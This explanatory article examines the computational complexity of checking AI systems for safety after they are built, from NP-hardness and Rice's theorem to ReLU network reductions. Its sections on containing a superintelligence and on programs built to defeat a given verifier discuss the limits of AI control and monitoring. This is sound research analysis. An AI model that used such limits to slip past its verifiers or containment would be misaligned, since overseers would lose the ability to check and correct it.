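# The computational complexity of verifying that an AI system is safe after it has been built

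## What does it mean to verify an AI system after it is built?

In computer science, to verify a system is to establish that it meets a precise statement of what it must do. Engineers verify microchips, communication protocols and aircraft software, and researchers now try to do the same for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set in training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Verification after the fact deals with systems that already exist and that their builders did not design with verification in mind. Most AI systems in use are of this sort, because developers train a model to perform well and then look for evidence that it is safe.

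Two branches of theory bear on whether such a check is feasible. Computability theory covers which problems any procedure can solve at all, and complexity theory covers how much time and memory the solutions take. A trained network counts as a program in both, so some results proved about programs decades ago also apply to AI systems.

### The question in symbols

Treat the system as a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). The input may be an image, a prompt or the whole history of a conversation. If the system picks its outputs partly at random, the random numbers can count as part of x. The specification is the precise statement of the property that the system must have. Write it as φ(x, y), which is true when y is an acceptable output for x. The system is safe, relative to φ, when

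**for every input x, φ(x, f(x)) holds.**

Suppose an AI agent issues commands on a company's computers, and let φ be "the output contains no command that deletes a file". This is a behavioural property, meaning it depends only on what the system outputs for each input. Two agents with different weights but identical outputs either both have it or both lack it. A design property, such as "every command goes through a short filter that discards deletions", concerns how the system is built. An engineer can confirm this design property by reading the filter and the code that routes commands through it, without understanding the network. If the filter works, the whole system satisfies φ, but the agent can no longer delete files that its users want gone.

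### Verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and outputs either "safe" or "not shown safe". "Not shown safe" is weaker than "unsafe", since the verifier may have found a violation or may have stopped without reaching a result.

A verifier is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. Neither property is useful alone, since a program that always prints "not shown safe" is sound and one that always prints "safe" is complete. A verifier should also be tractable, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input, which is the description of the system together with the specification. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A tractable method can still be too slow in practice, as n³ steps would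 be for a network with a billion weights. Yet for powerful enough systems, no verifier can meet even this weak requirement while being both sound and complete, which limits testing in particular.

Verifiers also differ in how much access they have to the system. With black-box access, a verifier can only choose an input x and observe f(x). With white-box access, it can also read the weights and the code. A customer who rents a model over the internet normally has black-box access, while the developer has white-box access. The complexity results below assume that the verifier has the full description of the system, so the difficulty does not come from the verifier lacking information about it.

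### One failure against every input

Showing that a system is unsafe takes one counterexample, an input x on which φ(x, f(x)) is false. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the system on x. Safety is a claim about every input, so no single run can establish it.

This asymmetry matters because the number of inputs is so large. Suppose a language model accepts prompts of exactly 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ such prompts. A machine that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. To output "safe" correctly, a verifier therefore has to use the structure of f to check enormous numbers of inputs at once. The theoretical question is how often that is possible and how much computation it takes.

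### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time for n objects grows no faster than nᵏ for some constant k (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*, December 3, 2026). The class NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. One example, from the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). A program can check a proposed list by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

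Whether a counterexample exists is also an NP question, provided that inputs are of reasonable length and the system runs quickly. The bad input serves as the evidence, as the list of names did. Whether the system is safe is the opposite question. "No input violates φ" is like "no 300 users are all mutual friends", in that a "no" answer has short evidence and a "yes" answer may have none. Problems of this kind make up the class coNP. Some papers on verification use the first question and others the second, so closely related results may appear as statements about NP or about coNP. The choice doesn't matter for a fast exact method, since one can flip its answer.

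A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. (This "complete" has nothing to do with complete verifiers.)

| Class | Problems in it | Small example | Does hardness for the class rule out a polynomial-time method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time | Does this network output "stop" for this one image? | No |
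| NP | "Yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check | Do 300 mutual friends exist? | Only if P ≠ NP |
| coNP | "No" answers have evidence that is quick to check | Is it true that no 300 mutual friends exist? | Only if P ≠ NP |
| Σ2P | "Is there a y such that, for every z, a quick check succeeds?" | Can some setting of a controller's switches prevent a crash on every input? | Only if P ≠ NP |
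| PSPACE | Polynomial memory suffices, however long the computation runs | Can the player to move force a win from this position in the board game Hex? | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| NEXP | Like NP, but the evidence and the check may be exponentially long | Can three colours fill a network of 2ⁿ nodes, which a short program describes, so that no linked nodes match? | Yes |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory suffices | Do two text-search patterns match the same strings, if the patterns may use a "repeat this part twice" operator? | Yes |
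| Undecidable problems (not a class of the same kind) | No procedure solves them on every input | Will this program ever halt? | Yes, and any slower method too |

Verification problems occur at nearly every level of computational complexity. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) collects results showing that verification is NP-complete for simple properties of networks built from ReLU units (units that output the larger of 0 and their input), PSPACE-complete when systems are checked against a standard logic of events in time, and EXPSPACE-complete for an idealised version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. For sufficiently expressive general programs, verification is undecidable, a result that goes back to Rice's theorem.

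### What a reduction shows

Theorists prove hardness by reduction, a translation of one problem into another. In the usual definition, which Bill Gasarch gives in the Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), problem A reduces to problem B if a fast translation g turns every instance x of A into an instance g(x) of B with the same yes-or-no answer. How fast g has to be depends on the purpose, and for NP it has to run in polynomial time.

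Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard starting point. An instance is a logical formula, such as

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c),

and the problem is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-complete. To translate it into verification, write a small program that takes values for a, b and c as its input, works out the formula, and outputs "delete" if the result is true and "wait" if it is false. Let the specification be that the program never outputs "delete". The program violates this specification exactly when the formula has a satisfying choice. Here it does: with a true, b false and c true, all three brackets are true, and that choice is the counterexample.

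Writing the program takes hardly longer than copying out the formula. A verifier that was sound, complete and tractable for even these toy programs would therefore solve every instance of SAT in polynomial time, and so every problem in NP. This means verification is at least as hard as SAT. The reverse translation, from verification into SAT, would not show that verification is hard, but it would be a practical method because a SAT solver could then do the work.

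Such programs exist and work well. This is consistent with worst-case hardness, which means only that no fast method works on every instance. If P ≠ NP, the reduction above shows that a fast verifier must fail on some programs, namely ones that encode difficult formulas. It does not show that most programs, or any that a company would deploy, are difficult to verify. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely meet an instance of an NP-complete problem they cannot solve unless they go looking for hard ones. Großmann similarly cautions that the listed verification results do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to check.

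This is limited evidence, because Fortnow is talking about the problems that people bring to SAT solvers, and verifying a network with billions of weights is not obviously one of them. Whether trained networks are among the easy instances is an empirical question that we can settle by running verifiers on them.

### Which results depend on an unproved assumption

Hardness for NP, coNP or Σ2P rules out a tractable method only if P ≠ NP. Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* defines the question as whether an ordinary algorithm can decide in polynomial time everything that a nondeterministic one, which may guess a solution and then check it, can. The question was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

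In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial (Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). This brought mathematicians closer to proving P ≠ NP, but experts disagree about when a proof will arrive. After that week's results, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) of feeling "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Eight days later, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he did not expect to live to see one, from people or machines, because a proof has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Both expect the answer to be P ≠ NP, so it seems reasonable to read NP-hardness results on that assumption.

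Even a proof that P = NP might not make verification practical. It would mean that a polynomial-time method for finding counterexamples exists, but that method might be far too slow to use. It would also mean that there is an efficient way to find any formal proof that is not too long, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

An assumption stronger than P ≠ NP has already been refuted. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, conjectured that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three variables per bracket) needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on n variables. Researchers used it to derive sharper lower bounds than P ≠ NP supports. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it. Any hardness result that relies on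 the hypothesis or its stronger variant is no longer supported, although it may still be true, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutations don't affect P ≠ NP, because the new running time is still far more than polynomial. They also didn't make any software faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm uses exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers any input that could fit in a computer.

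Other hardness results need no such assumption. Undecidability results are proved outright. It is also proved that algorithms can solve strictly more problems when given exponentially more time or memory, so no NEXP-hard or EXPSPACE-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, whether or not P equals NP. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) can therefore call basic verification problems for its idealised transformers "provably intractable", although its more exact estimate, that these problems require doubly exponential time, does rest on standard assumptions. These results all concern the worst case, and an EXPSPACE-hard problem can still have many easy instances.

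### The need for a specification

Verification requires somebody to have written φ down. A programmer can do this in a few lines for "no command deletes a file", but nobody has done it for "aligned with human values", and Großmann distinguishes three reasons. First, people disagree about what the target should be, and their instructions, intentions, preferences and values are different things that can conflict. Second, even with a target chosen, it is hard to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. Third, the target changes over time, partly because AI systems that many people use may change the values people use to judge those systems.

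Calling a system misaligned whenever it causes harm does not avoid the problem, because a usable φ has to be fixed in advance. Großmann makes this objection with a thought experiment in which an AI system invents the transformer in 2000. The invention looks fine by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later do severe damage, a test by outcomes makes the system misaligned in retrospect, but no verifier could have applied that test in 2000. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead of with one set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that one must then define a fair process, which is again a specification problem. The argument is strong against φ as a formula for human values in general but much weaker against narrow properties. Großmann accepts that developers can state those explicitly,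 for instance by restricting an agent to approved actions.

Narrow specifications can still be wrong. Mathematicians have met this problem with Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Gasarch observes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that the worry is more about the translation into Lean than about bugs in Lean, because Lean may verify a proof of a different theorem from the one intended. Szeider therefore read the formal statement behind OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that it expressed the intended claim, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Szeider could compare the statement with a published theorem, but someone who reads a formal specification of safe behaviour usually has only an informal idea of what it should capture.

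## Can one procedure decide whether any given program is safe?

Even if the safety property φ is written correctly and is as narrow as "the system never deletes a file", no verifier can accept every program, always finish, and output "safe" exactly when the program satisfies φ. This holds however much time and memory the verifier has. The proof is short and goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Most of the disagreement is about what the result implies for AI systems, which are particular programs running on finite machines.

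### The halting reduction

The halting problem is to determine, for any program T and input I, whether T eventually stops when it runs on I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I. Suppose a procedure D could. A programmer could then write a program G that takes a program's text as input, uses D to determine whether that program halts on its own text, and then loops forever if D's answer is "halts" or stops if D's answer is "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever D answers about that case, so D is wrong.

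Safety inherits this impossibility through a reduction, as verification inherited the hardness of SAT. Take any T and I, and write a new program W with two steps:

1. Run T on I in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which T's commands have no outside effect.
2. When T stops, delete a file.

If T halts on I, W reaches the second step and violates φ. If T runs forever, W never reaches that step, so it deletes nothing and satisfies φ. The ideal verifier would therefore output "safe" for W exactly when T runs forever, and anyone who had it could solve the halting problem by writing W and submitting it. This holds even if the verifier can read all of W's code, and nobody has to run W.

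T can be an ordinary program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is a few lines long and easy to read. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test of reasonable length, but proving it safe would prove the conjecture.

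### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in the early 1950s that file deletion is nothing special:

**Every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.**

The proof generalises W. For any such property, we can assume that a program which runs forever without any output lacks it, since otherwise the same argument works on the opposite property. Some other program, b, has the property. We can then write a program that first runs T on I silently and then behaves exactly like b. If T halts, the new program behaves like b and has the property. If T runs forever, the new program behaves like the silent program and lacks it. A procedure that could recognise the property would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem originally covered the function that a program computes, and Pérez-Acle extends it to the actions that an observer can see a program take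 as it runs.

The theorem does not cover design properties. "The code contains no delete command" is a fact about the text, so a verifier can check it by scanning the code. In a language where programs can delete files only through that command, this check is also a sound verifier for φ, and it always finishes. But it is incomplete, because it rejects programs that contain the command but never reach it. Engineers often accept this trade-off. The Linux kernel, for instance, loads extension programs only if its built-in verifier can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

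The share of safe programs that a crude check like this rejects depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle enumerated every machine of a certain simple type with three, four and five internal states, and passed only those that contained no forbidden operation. The check never passed an unsafe machine, but it passed only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Exact answers were available for machines this small, so the check rejected safe machines because it was crude, not because of undecidability.

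### What evidence can confirm

A procedure that cannot decide every case may still be able to confirm every violation. If the safety property is "never deletes a file", a verifier can run an unsafe program until it deletes one, and the number of steps taken serves as a certificate of the violation. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of machine-checkable certificates can do the same for safety, covering every safe program without also covering some unsafe ones.

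Two other requirements are harder to check. Confidentiality here means that a program publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it holds, and responsiveness means that every request eventually gets an answer. For both, checkable evidence can confirm neither every compliant program nor every violation. While a request is unanswered, an observer cannot tell whether the program is slow or stuck, and an answer to one request does not show that the next will be answered. In general, evidence can confirm that a program meets a behavioural requirement only if some finite record of visible events settles the matter permanently. The requirement "calls the audit function on this test input" meets that condition.

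For any sound verifier, one can also write a safe program that it fails to pass. Let q be a program that searches for a certificate that would make the verifier pass q, and deletes a file if it finds one. (Programs can refer to their own code by a standard construction.) If such a certificate existed, q would find it and delete a file, so the verifier would have passed an unsafe program, which a sound verifier never does. So no such certificate exists, and q is safe because it searches forever without deleting anything. If the verifier's code is n bits long, q is about n bits long too. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound checkers, and each q was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

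Anyone who trusts the verifier and follows this argument knows that q is safe. The failure to pass q is therefore a limitation of that particular verifier. A stronger verifier can pass q, but there will be another safe program that it cannot pass.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known application of these theorems to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define Harm(R, D), which determines whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, and Control(R, D), which stops the run if it will and allows it otherwise. They then build W with a harmful routine in place of the file deletion, and conclude that no program computes Harm for every R and D.

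To extend this argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They infer that containing such a program is "incomputable". They answer the objection that engineers do verify programs by arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under such restrictions.

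Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) disputed the inference within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about a procedure for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. In response to the assumption about simulating any machine, CSER argues that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

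This reply is right, and being able to run any program is not enough to make a system's safety undecidable. Consider an interpreter that runs every program it receives in a sandbox with no access to files. It can simulate every Turing machine, and a file-deleting operation may well exist elsewhere in its language, yet checking the sandbox is enough to prove that it never deletes a file. Safety can become undecidable when the outcome of an arbitrary computation can trigger the harmful operation. Even then, if the interpreter gives every submitted program access to the files, the whole system is easily shown to be unsafe, because somebody could submit a program that deletes one. It remains undecidable which inputs have that effect.

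*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. Some questions about such a system are indeed undecidable, such as which inputs make it halt, but a given safety property may still be decidable.

The 2021 paper also defines "contained" strictly. A control strategy must be both sound and complete, blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a guard that blocks all harmful runs and some harmless ones. Such a guard may be too restrictive to be useful, as Alfonseca and colleagues worry, but how restrictive it has to be is an engineering question that computability theory doesn't answer.

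They concede that approximate solutions exist, with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate at best. The first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), had no such passage. The error rate has to be the share of programs the verifier gets wrong, rather than a randomised verifier's chance of erring on each program. Pérez-Acle shows that a verifier that used coin flips and was right with probability at least 2/3 on every program could be turned into a deterministic one that was always right, which is impossible. A low error rate across all programs therefore offers little protection if someone is choosing programs to get past the verifier.

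CSER also remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and there is some experimental support for this. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and compared short test runs with the correct labels, excluding unresolved programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and a run of 128 steps detected all of them. However, random programs of this length are a poor guide to code that a capable system writes for a purpose. The Goldbach program also shows that a hard case can arise without anyone trying to defeat a verifier. CSER accepts that complex AI programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a major source of risk.

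### Machines that always halt

If undecidability comes from programs that may run forever, one remedy is to use only systems that are certain to halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and developed it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Their specification is a computable "judge" function that, like φ, returns true or false for each input and output. Developers would start from a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to have the desired property and to preserve it in combination. Every system they compose from these parts, of which there are infinitely many, would then have the property too, although no procedure can sort arbitrary programs into aligned and misaligned ones.

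Composing a neural network that always halts is simple, because each layer performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and activation functions, so any finite stack of layers finishes. If the inputs are L bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge to each output. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is intractable. Melo and colleagues therefore also suggest generalizing the filter that discards deletions. The general filter would run the judge on every output during use and replace any output the judge rejects with a fixed acceptable one.

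They also claim that if halting is decidable, a system's other non-trivial properties are too. This is true if inputs have a fixed length, but not in general. For example, suppose a program receives a number n, runs T on I for at most n steps, deletes a file if T has stopped by then, and outputs "wait" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but it is safe for all n if and only if T runs forever, so deciding whether it is safe is impossible, as it was for W. A verifier therefore needs a bound on the inputs as well as on the running time.

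Loops can also remove the guarantee. A language model produces tokens until it emits an end marker, which might never happen, so operators cap the number of tokens. An agent wraps the model in an outer loop that may have no cap, and a judge defined for single outputs doesn't cover what the loop does over time. Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter, or a parameter inside the model that forces it into a final state after a set number of iterations.

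The paper also suggests a utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. The paper presents this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but the guarantee holds only if the system maximises U. That assumes an answer to the problem the paper sets out to solve, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers specified. A step counter outside the model does not require this assumption.

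Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. They also want the number of possibilities to be manageable, on the order of 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. An exhaustive check of 2⁸⁰ inputs covers every input of 80 bits, or about ten characters of plain text.

### The objection from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

One objection to this proposal, based on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, is that finiteness only moves the undecidability elsewhere. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as computers and the links between them. A first-order sentence describes a structure with phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object", as in "every computer has a link to some other computer". Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide whether any given first-order sentence is true in every finite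 structure, or even list all the sentences that are.

The proof is again a reduction from halting. For any program T, one can write a sentence that is true only of finite structures that encode a complete record of a halting run of T, including the memory contents at each step. Such a record exists exactly if T halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly if T runs forever.

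Applied to AI, the argument is that a safety guarantee should hold on every finite hardware configuration, which makes it a claim about all finite structures, and that no algorithm can certify such claims in general. This is correct, but a deployed system is one finite structure, and exhaustive search settles any first-order sentence about it. Exhaustive search also settles the sentence for all configurations up to a stated size, since only finitely many of them are essentially different. A particular property may even have a proof that covers every size at once. For example, a filter that discards all deletions does so however much memory the machine has.

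The theorem therefore rules out a general procedure for finite structures of unlimited size, but halting-only machines do not require unlimited size. As with the n-step program, each case is finite and can be checked, and the problem is undecidable because there is no limit on the cases. The objection is stronger when it concerns the amount of computation needed, because checking even one finite structure can take more than is feasible.

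### A limit from Kolmogorov complexity

Gödel's incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and machine-checkable proofs cannot prove some true statements. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to identify which true safety statements a verifier will miss. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a typical string of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan uses x to encode a single interaction (an input, the system's output and a policy) and P(x) to mean that the output complies with the policy.

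The theorem is that a sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is above some threshold that depends on the system. Suppose it did prove one for some large n. A program could then go through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement for that n, and print the x in it. That program consists of a fixed part, which describes the search and the proof system, plus the digits of n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. It prints x even though the system has proved that no program of a million bits or fewer can do so, which contradicts the system's soundness.

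This theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed sound verifier can certify all compliant instances above any given complexity. The theorem is about proving both that x complies with the policy P and that K(x) > n, and the obstacle is entirely in the second part. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that such statements cannot be proved within a proof system for large n, whatever P is. Suppose the policy is "the output is the word *stop*" and the input is a camera image full of random noise. The image makes K(x) enormous, but a verifier can still certify compliance by checking one word, without having to prove that the image is so complex.

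More generally, if a computation can check the policy on one input and output, the record of that computation is a proof of P(x), and a verifier that accepts such records certifies every compliant instance. If no computation can do this, there may be compliant instances that no sound verifier can certify, but that follows from ordinary undecidability, without Kolmogorov complexity. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a fixed verifier. But Hasan's definition already lets a verifier accept any valid proof, so the limit, if it were real, would apply to the attached proofs too.

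The result therefore adds little about safety beyond Gödel's and Chaitin's theorems. It also applies to single interactions, while a claim that a system is safe covers all of them. Pérez-Acle's program q comes closer to Hasan's goal because it relates the size of a verifier to the size of a safe program that the verifier fails to recognize as safe.

### Finite context and finite precision

Networks with unlimited precision and running time can simulate any program, and Rice's theorem applies to them. Deployed models, however, store each number in a fixed number of bits, read at most a fixed number of tokens and, when the operator caps the output, stop after a fixed number of steps. Such a model is a function on a finite set of inputs, so for any φ that a program can evaluate, one could in principle decide whether the model is safe by trying every input.

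*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) nevertheless states a Gödel-style limit for systems with a finite context window: for any checker, there is a truth about the possible inputs that no prompt of permitted length leads the checker to confirm. Such a limit can hold for a checker restricted in size or in the evidence it may read, but it is not undecidability, because a finite set of inputs always has a table of right answers, even if nobody could ever compute or store it.

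Agents need more care because they write and run their own programs, which could include the Goldbach search if they have access to a command line. But an agent's computer is finite too. A program with m bits of memory, counting its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ different states. A verifier can therefore decide whether the program ever deletes a file by running it for 2ᵐ steps. If it hasn't deleted one by then, it has returned to an earlier state and will only repeat itself. With a kilobyte of memory, this means up to 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps.

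Pérez-Acle proves that no method avoids this much computation on every program. Suppose programs may run for T steps (T is now a number), and a verifier always determines correctly whether a program deletes a file within that limit. A program can run the verifier on its own code, delete a file if the result is "safe", and do nothing otherwise. If the verifier finishes early enough for the program to act on the result within T steps, the result is wrong. The verifier must therefore spend roughly T steps on this program, about as long as running it in a sandbox would take. Setting T to 2ᵐ gives the same bound for a finite machine. By a similar argument, the verifier needs at least about as much memory as the programs it checks. Pérez-Acle tested eight verifiers, each against the program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the full run was right every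 time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

These are worst-case results, and each program that defeats a verifier contains a copy of that verifier. A verifier can still be both fast and sound if it is allowed to answer "not shown safe". If an agent's code has a time limit, the operator can instead run it in a sandbox for that long and see what it does.

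## How hard is it to check a finite neural network?

A neural network without loops always finishes, and its structure is much simpler than the programs in the halting arguments. On many networks, a verifier can use this structure to avoid trying every input. But if P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on every network, even if the networks have only one layer between input and output.

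### The problem for ReLU networks

Most of the results concern ReLU networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias to get a total z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise. The units form layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

A specification for such a network usually consists of a box of inputs, with lower and upper limits on each input number, and a forbidden region of outputs, defined by linear inequalities. The network is safe if no input in the box produces an output in the forbidden region.

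The standard test case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network reads five numbers that describe the position, heading and speed of an intruding aircraft relative to its own, and scores five instructions, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right". The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties of these networks. One property is that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Because the inputs are real numbers, infinitely many of them meet these conditions.

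### The first proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues also gave the first proof that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, which makes establishing safety coNP-complete. The claim was correct, but the proofs of NP membership and NP-hardness both had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

The first half of the proof has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the quick-to-check evidence. But a real number can have any number of digits, and they didn't show why a violating input with reasonably few digits should exist. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, every unit outputs either its total or 0, so the whole network becomes one linear function. Checking whether some input in the box fits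 the list and produces a forbidden output then means solving a linear program (a set of linear inequalities), which can be done in polynomial time. A linear program that has a solution also has one with reasonably few digits, so this argument also supplies the step missing from the original proof, as the longer *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) notes.

The second half of the proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, in which each clause contains three literals (variables or their negations), as in (a or not b or c). Katz and colleagues gave the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Since the inputs can also take values in between, they added a filter meant to pass only inputs very close to 0 or 1, but it passes everything from 0 to 1.

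For example, no assignment satisfies all eight clauses that can be formed from a, b and c by negating some, all or none of them, because each assignment makes exactly one clause false. The original network counts a clause as true if the values of its three literals add up to at least 1. If a, b and c are all ½, every clause adds up to 1½, so the network counts all eight as true and the unsatisfiable formula appears satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replaced the filter with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this half separately in an extended version of their paper.

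Sälzer and Lange then looked for restrictions that would make the problem easy, but it stayed NP-hard under most of the restrictions they tried. It is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It is also NP-hard when weights and biases can take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number), or when no unit has more than two inputs. Making a network shallow, storing its weights at low precision or removing connections therefore does not by itself guarantee a fast exact check.

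*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, when the specification only requires the output to stay at or below a threshold. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is coNP-complete for networks only four units wide. It also shows that some related problems become even harder when a system applies the same network repeatedly.

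### Turning a formula into a network

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a reduction that is simple enough to check by hand. The network has one hidden layer, with four ReLU units for each clause, and one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. If a variable's input is x, the literal for that variable has the value x and its negation has the value 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have the values p, q and r, the four units are:

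- three literal units, which compute max(0, p − ½), max(0, q − ½) and max(0, r − ½), each with an output weight of ⅔
- one overflow unit, which computes max(0, (p + q + r)/3 − ⅓), with an output weight of −1

The network adds up the weighted results for all clauses. If every input is exactly 0 or 1, a clause contributes the following:

| True literals in the clause | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Total |
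|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | −⅔ | ⅓ |

The overflow unit cancels the extra amount added by a second or third true literal, so a satisfied clause always contributes ⅓ and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0.

Inputs between 0 and 1 broke the original reduction, but here they never give an advantage over inputs of exactly 0 or 1. For example, the clause (a or not b or c) with a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3 has literal values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. Only the first literal unit is on, and it contributes ⅔ × 0.4, or about 0.267. The average of the three values is about 0.467, so the overflow unit subtracts about 0.133, which leaves a total of about 0.133 for the clause. Rounding the inputs to a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 raises the clause's total to about 0.333.

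The same holds for every clause and every input. Let D be the sum of the distances from p, q and r to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some algebra turns the clause's contribution into

**min((p + q + r)/3, ⅓) − D/3.**

This is never more than ⅓. If rounding the inputs makes the clause false, then p, q and r are all at most ½, so D equals p + q + r and the contribution is at most 0. No input can therefore score higher than the true-or-false assignment to which it rounds. For a formula with m clauses, of which every assignment fails at least u, the maximum output is exactly

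**(m − u)/3.**

Soltanalian compared this formula with the results of a numerical optimiser on 18 random formulas, and the two agreed to within 10⁻¹⁴.

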